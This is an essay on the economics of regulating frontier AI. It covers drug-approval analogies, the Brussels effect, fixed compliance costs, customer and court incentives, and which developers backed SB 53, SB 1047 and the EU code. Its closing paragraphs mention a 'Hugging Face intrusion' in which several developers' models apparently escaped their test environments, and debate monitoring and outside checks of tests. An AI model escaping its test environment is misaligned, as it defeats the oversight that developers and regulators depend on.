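The law probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Drug research also became less productive during the 1960s in Britain, which didn't have the same law. Some of the missing drugs would have had little value, although Peltzman tried to allow for this by using experts' evaluations.

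Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that this kind of accounting leaves out a service the regulator provides to the industry. Patients and doctors can't easily tell whether a new drug works. If nobody certifies that it does, they may refuse to pay what a good drug is worth, and companies that make good drugs may leave the market. Economists call this a market for "lemons," after the slang for bad used cars.

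Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $100 to a patient and the other half are worthless, and nobody can tell them apart. Patients will pay about $50 for any of them. A company whose effective drug costs $70 per patient to develop and make would lose $20 on each sale. If a trusted regulator confirms that the drug works, the company can charge up to $100.

| | Price | Cost of the drug | Cost of approval | Profit per patient |
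|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $50 | $70 | None | –$20 |
| Cheap approval | $100 | $70 | $20 | $10 |
| Expensive approval | $100 | $70 | $40 | –$10 |

Katz and Peltzman can therefore both be right. Approval can create a market for a good drug, but slow or expensive approval can destroy that market. *Peltzman Revisited* found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. People got the main Covid-19 vaccines much sooner, and they had some assurance that the vaccines worked because regulators still required large trials before authorizing them.

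Approval would create less value for frontier AI than for drugs, even if a government had an equally good test. A patient who buys an approved drug benefits from knowing that it works, but a law firm that subscribes to an AI model gains almost nothing extra from knowing that the model won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. The firm would care much more about whether the model invents court cases or leaks clients' documents. A mark of quality could help sell accuracy and confidentiality, but catastrophic risk falls mostly on people who aren't customers. Developers also have little official approval to advertise, since neither the state laws nor the EU's code certifies that a model is safe.

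### When companies adopt the strictest rule everywhere

A large jurisdiction can influence companies far beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of it. Other governments may copy an EU law, as California and Brazil did with parts of the GDPR. Companies may also apply the EU's standard to all their customers, as Apple and Google did for much of their handling of personal data, because running separate systems would cost more.

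The second form depends on whether companies can leave the market or treat it separately. In AI, that varies from duty to duty. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from the EU and Apple delayed new AI features there, and both cited regulation. A developer can withhold or delay a finished product in one market fairly easily, but it can't secure the same model weights for Europeans alone. Duties about security, training and testing before a model's first release are therefore the most likely to spread. Reports and updates after release are easier to confine to one place, as OpenAI has done by promising some updates only for models subject to the AI Act.

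In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois, wherever their customers are. This is plausible because a developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law will have one audit of the company, not a separate one for its Illinois users. But it is still a forecast, since two of the three laws aren't in force yet.

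A widely adopted rule can reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend an extra month testing a model. The month costs each $50 million, and a developer that tests while its rival doesn't loses another $200 million in customers. Each is tempted to skip the tests, and even a careful developer may decide it can't afford them. If a rule makes both test, each loses only $50 million. The rule saves a careful developer $200 million compared with testing alone, but doesn't give it an advantage over its rival. This works only if the penalty for skipping the tests is large enough to deter the rival.

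### Why exporting rules may not produce strong companies

Strict rules create demand for products that help companies comply, but foreign companies can supply those products. European officials hoped that the GDPR would create a strong European industry in privacy technology, such as software that analyzes data without revealing whose it is. Governments and companies around the world adopted many of the GDPR's ideas, but Meyers and de Streel report that the United States now leads in privacy technology. They think this is largely because American startups can raise money for risky projects more easily and can dismiss staff more cheaply if a project fails.

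Regulation has helped European companies more when they already had relevant strengths. In the 1990s, the EU's support for a single mobile phone standard, GSM, helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. Both had helped develop the standard, and it gave them a large home market while American companies were still backing competing systems. Such an advantage may not last. Climate rules gave European green technology companies an early lead, but China now dominates many of those markets.

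Europe's position in frontier AI looks more like its position in privacy technology. Most developers subject to the AI Act's heaviest duties are American, and Mistral is the only European company among the code's main signatories. If companies learn how to measure and control dangerous abilities by following the code, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably learn at least as much as Mistral. Meyers and de Streel also note that few other countries have used the AI Act as a model, so European developers may have to meet requirements that some foreign competitors don't face at home.

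China is the opposite case, with little influence on other countries' AI laws so far but a strong domestic industry. Its developers need approval to launch a public chatbot, and officials often change the rules. Bruegel nevertheless reported in March 2026 that China's best models were an estimated two months behind America's. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Bruegel counts $119 billion of private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2024, more than twice the EU's roughly $50 billion but far below America's $471 billion.

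China's experience is good evidence that strict regulation and frequent changes don't prevent a country from building advanced AI. It doesn't show that they help, because China also has a huge home market that the leading American chatbots don't officially serve, cheaper industrial electricity than Europe, and a government that invests heavily in the technology. Its companies might have moved faster under lighter rules. Few of China's binding rules concern catastrophic risk, so these companies' success can't show how a strict version of SB 53 would affect a developer.

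### What compliance costs a developer

Many compliance costs are fixed. A company needs lawyers, an auditor and people to write reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $10 million a year, the burden depends almost entirely on the company's size.

| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% |

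The GDPR shows that strict regulation can give large companies an advantage over small ones. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of companies in 61 countries, in which those heavily exposed to the EU market lost an average of 8% of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. The large companies didn't have to become better at protecting privacy to gain this advantage. Ambec and colleagues describe the same possibility in environmental regulation, where a rule that makes it hard to enter an industry can raise prices and profits for existing companies, even if none of them innovates.

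The US state laws avoid much of this problem by placing their heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. But a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million could suddenly face a cost equal to 2% of its revenue. Increasing the duties gradually would be fairer but more complicated. The EU's duties for the most capable models depend on the model instead of the developer's revenue, so a small company that trained one would have to meet them too.

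Compliance is still unlikely to be the main barrier to competing at the frontier. Training a single model above the state threshold can cost more than $100 million in computation alone, and a company that can raise that much can probably raise another $10 million. Regulation would threaten competition more if legislators extended the same duties to much smaller models, or if a delay in approval erased a startup's lead of a few months over a larger rival.

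### Whether customers and courts reward safety

According to Crum, Bradford has suggested that EU companies could gain if customers prefer AI that meets high standards. There is little direct evidence that buyers reward developers for reducing severe risks. Some studies link privacy rules to small improvements in consumer trust, but people who trust a company slightly more won't necessarily pay more for its product. Privacy rules also protect the customers themselves, so even strong evidence that customers reward privacy might not apply to protection against weapons or loss of control.

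If trust in AI did rise, the whole industry might benefit. Passengers mostly choose flights without comparing airlines' accident rates, partly because they assume that regulators have made all airlines safe. That confidence benefits every airline but doesn't give the safest one an advantage over the others. A developer would gain an advantage over its rivals only if customers could compare them. Illinois's published audit summaries could make this possible from 2028. Researchers could then check whether companies that buy AI switch developers after a bad audit, which would be better evidence than a survey asking whether they value safety.

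Large business customers may be the most likely to care about a developer's audit results, because they can be sued. A bank could show that it had taken care by pointing to the good audit of the developer it chose. But the audit would have to cover the risk that led to the lawsuit. An auditor's finding that a developer followed its plan for preventing biological weapons misuse would not help a bank whose chatbot gave customers false information about their loans.

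Compliance can also help a developer defend itself in court, but how much it helps depends on the law. Under US negligence law, a company that followed a safety statute can generally use this as evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still decide that it should have done more. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their safety. A year later it ruled that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a lawsuit by a patient who had lost an arm after being injected with the drug. The rulings differed largely because the two federal statutes are worded differently.

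A legislature could make strict AI rules more attractive to developers by giving those that comply some protection from lawsuits. This would be a poor bargain if the rules only required a developer to follow its own plan, which could be weak. It would make more sense to protect developers that pass a demanding outside test, and only from lawsuits over the risks that the test covers.

### Which laws developers support

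Developers' positions on particular laws give some indication of what they expect to gain or lose.

| Company | Supported | Opposed or declined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Illinois's SB 315; additions to SB 53 after the Hugging Face intrusion; the EU code | California's SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | SB 53; the EU code | An early version of SB 1047 |
| Google | The EU code | SB 1047 |
| Meta | None of these | SB 1047; the EU code |
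| xAI | The EU code's safety chapter | The rest of the EU code |

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than California, should regulate frontier AI.

Large developers probably supported SB 53 and SB 315 because the laws seemed affordable to companies that already published safety frameworks, and less threatening than a stricter bill or different rules in every state. People who distrust the industry often say that large developers support regulation to keep out small ones, but that doesn't fit these laws very well, because a company that wanted to burden startups would have asked for a lower revenue threshold. A company may also support a law because its leaders think the risks are serious, which is hard to distinguish from self-interest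 when compliance costs the company little.

Opposition is no easier to interpret. Meta's objection to the EU code and OpenAI's to SB 1047 may reflect real problems with how the rules were written. But a company that opposes a rule has a reason to overstate its cost, as the paper industry's forecasts showed. Meyers and de Streel suggest checking who else agrees, and being especially skeptical when large, established companies want to remove a rule that smaller and younger ones want to keep.

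Legislators can learn more about a company's support for a rule by asking what the company would have to change to comply. When OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their models during testing, it was already strengthening its own safeguards after the Hugging Face intrusion. The new duty would have required relatively little extra work from OpenAI and made its rivals do the same monitoring. The rivals' models had escaped too, so OpenAI's advantage doesn't make it a bad rule. But legislators would have learned more about how far OpenAI was willing to go by asking whether it supported an outside check of each test environment before testing began, with the power to stop the test.
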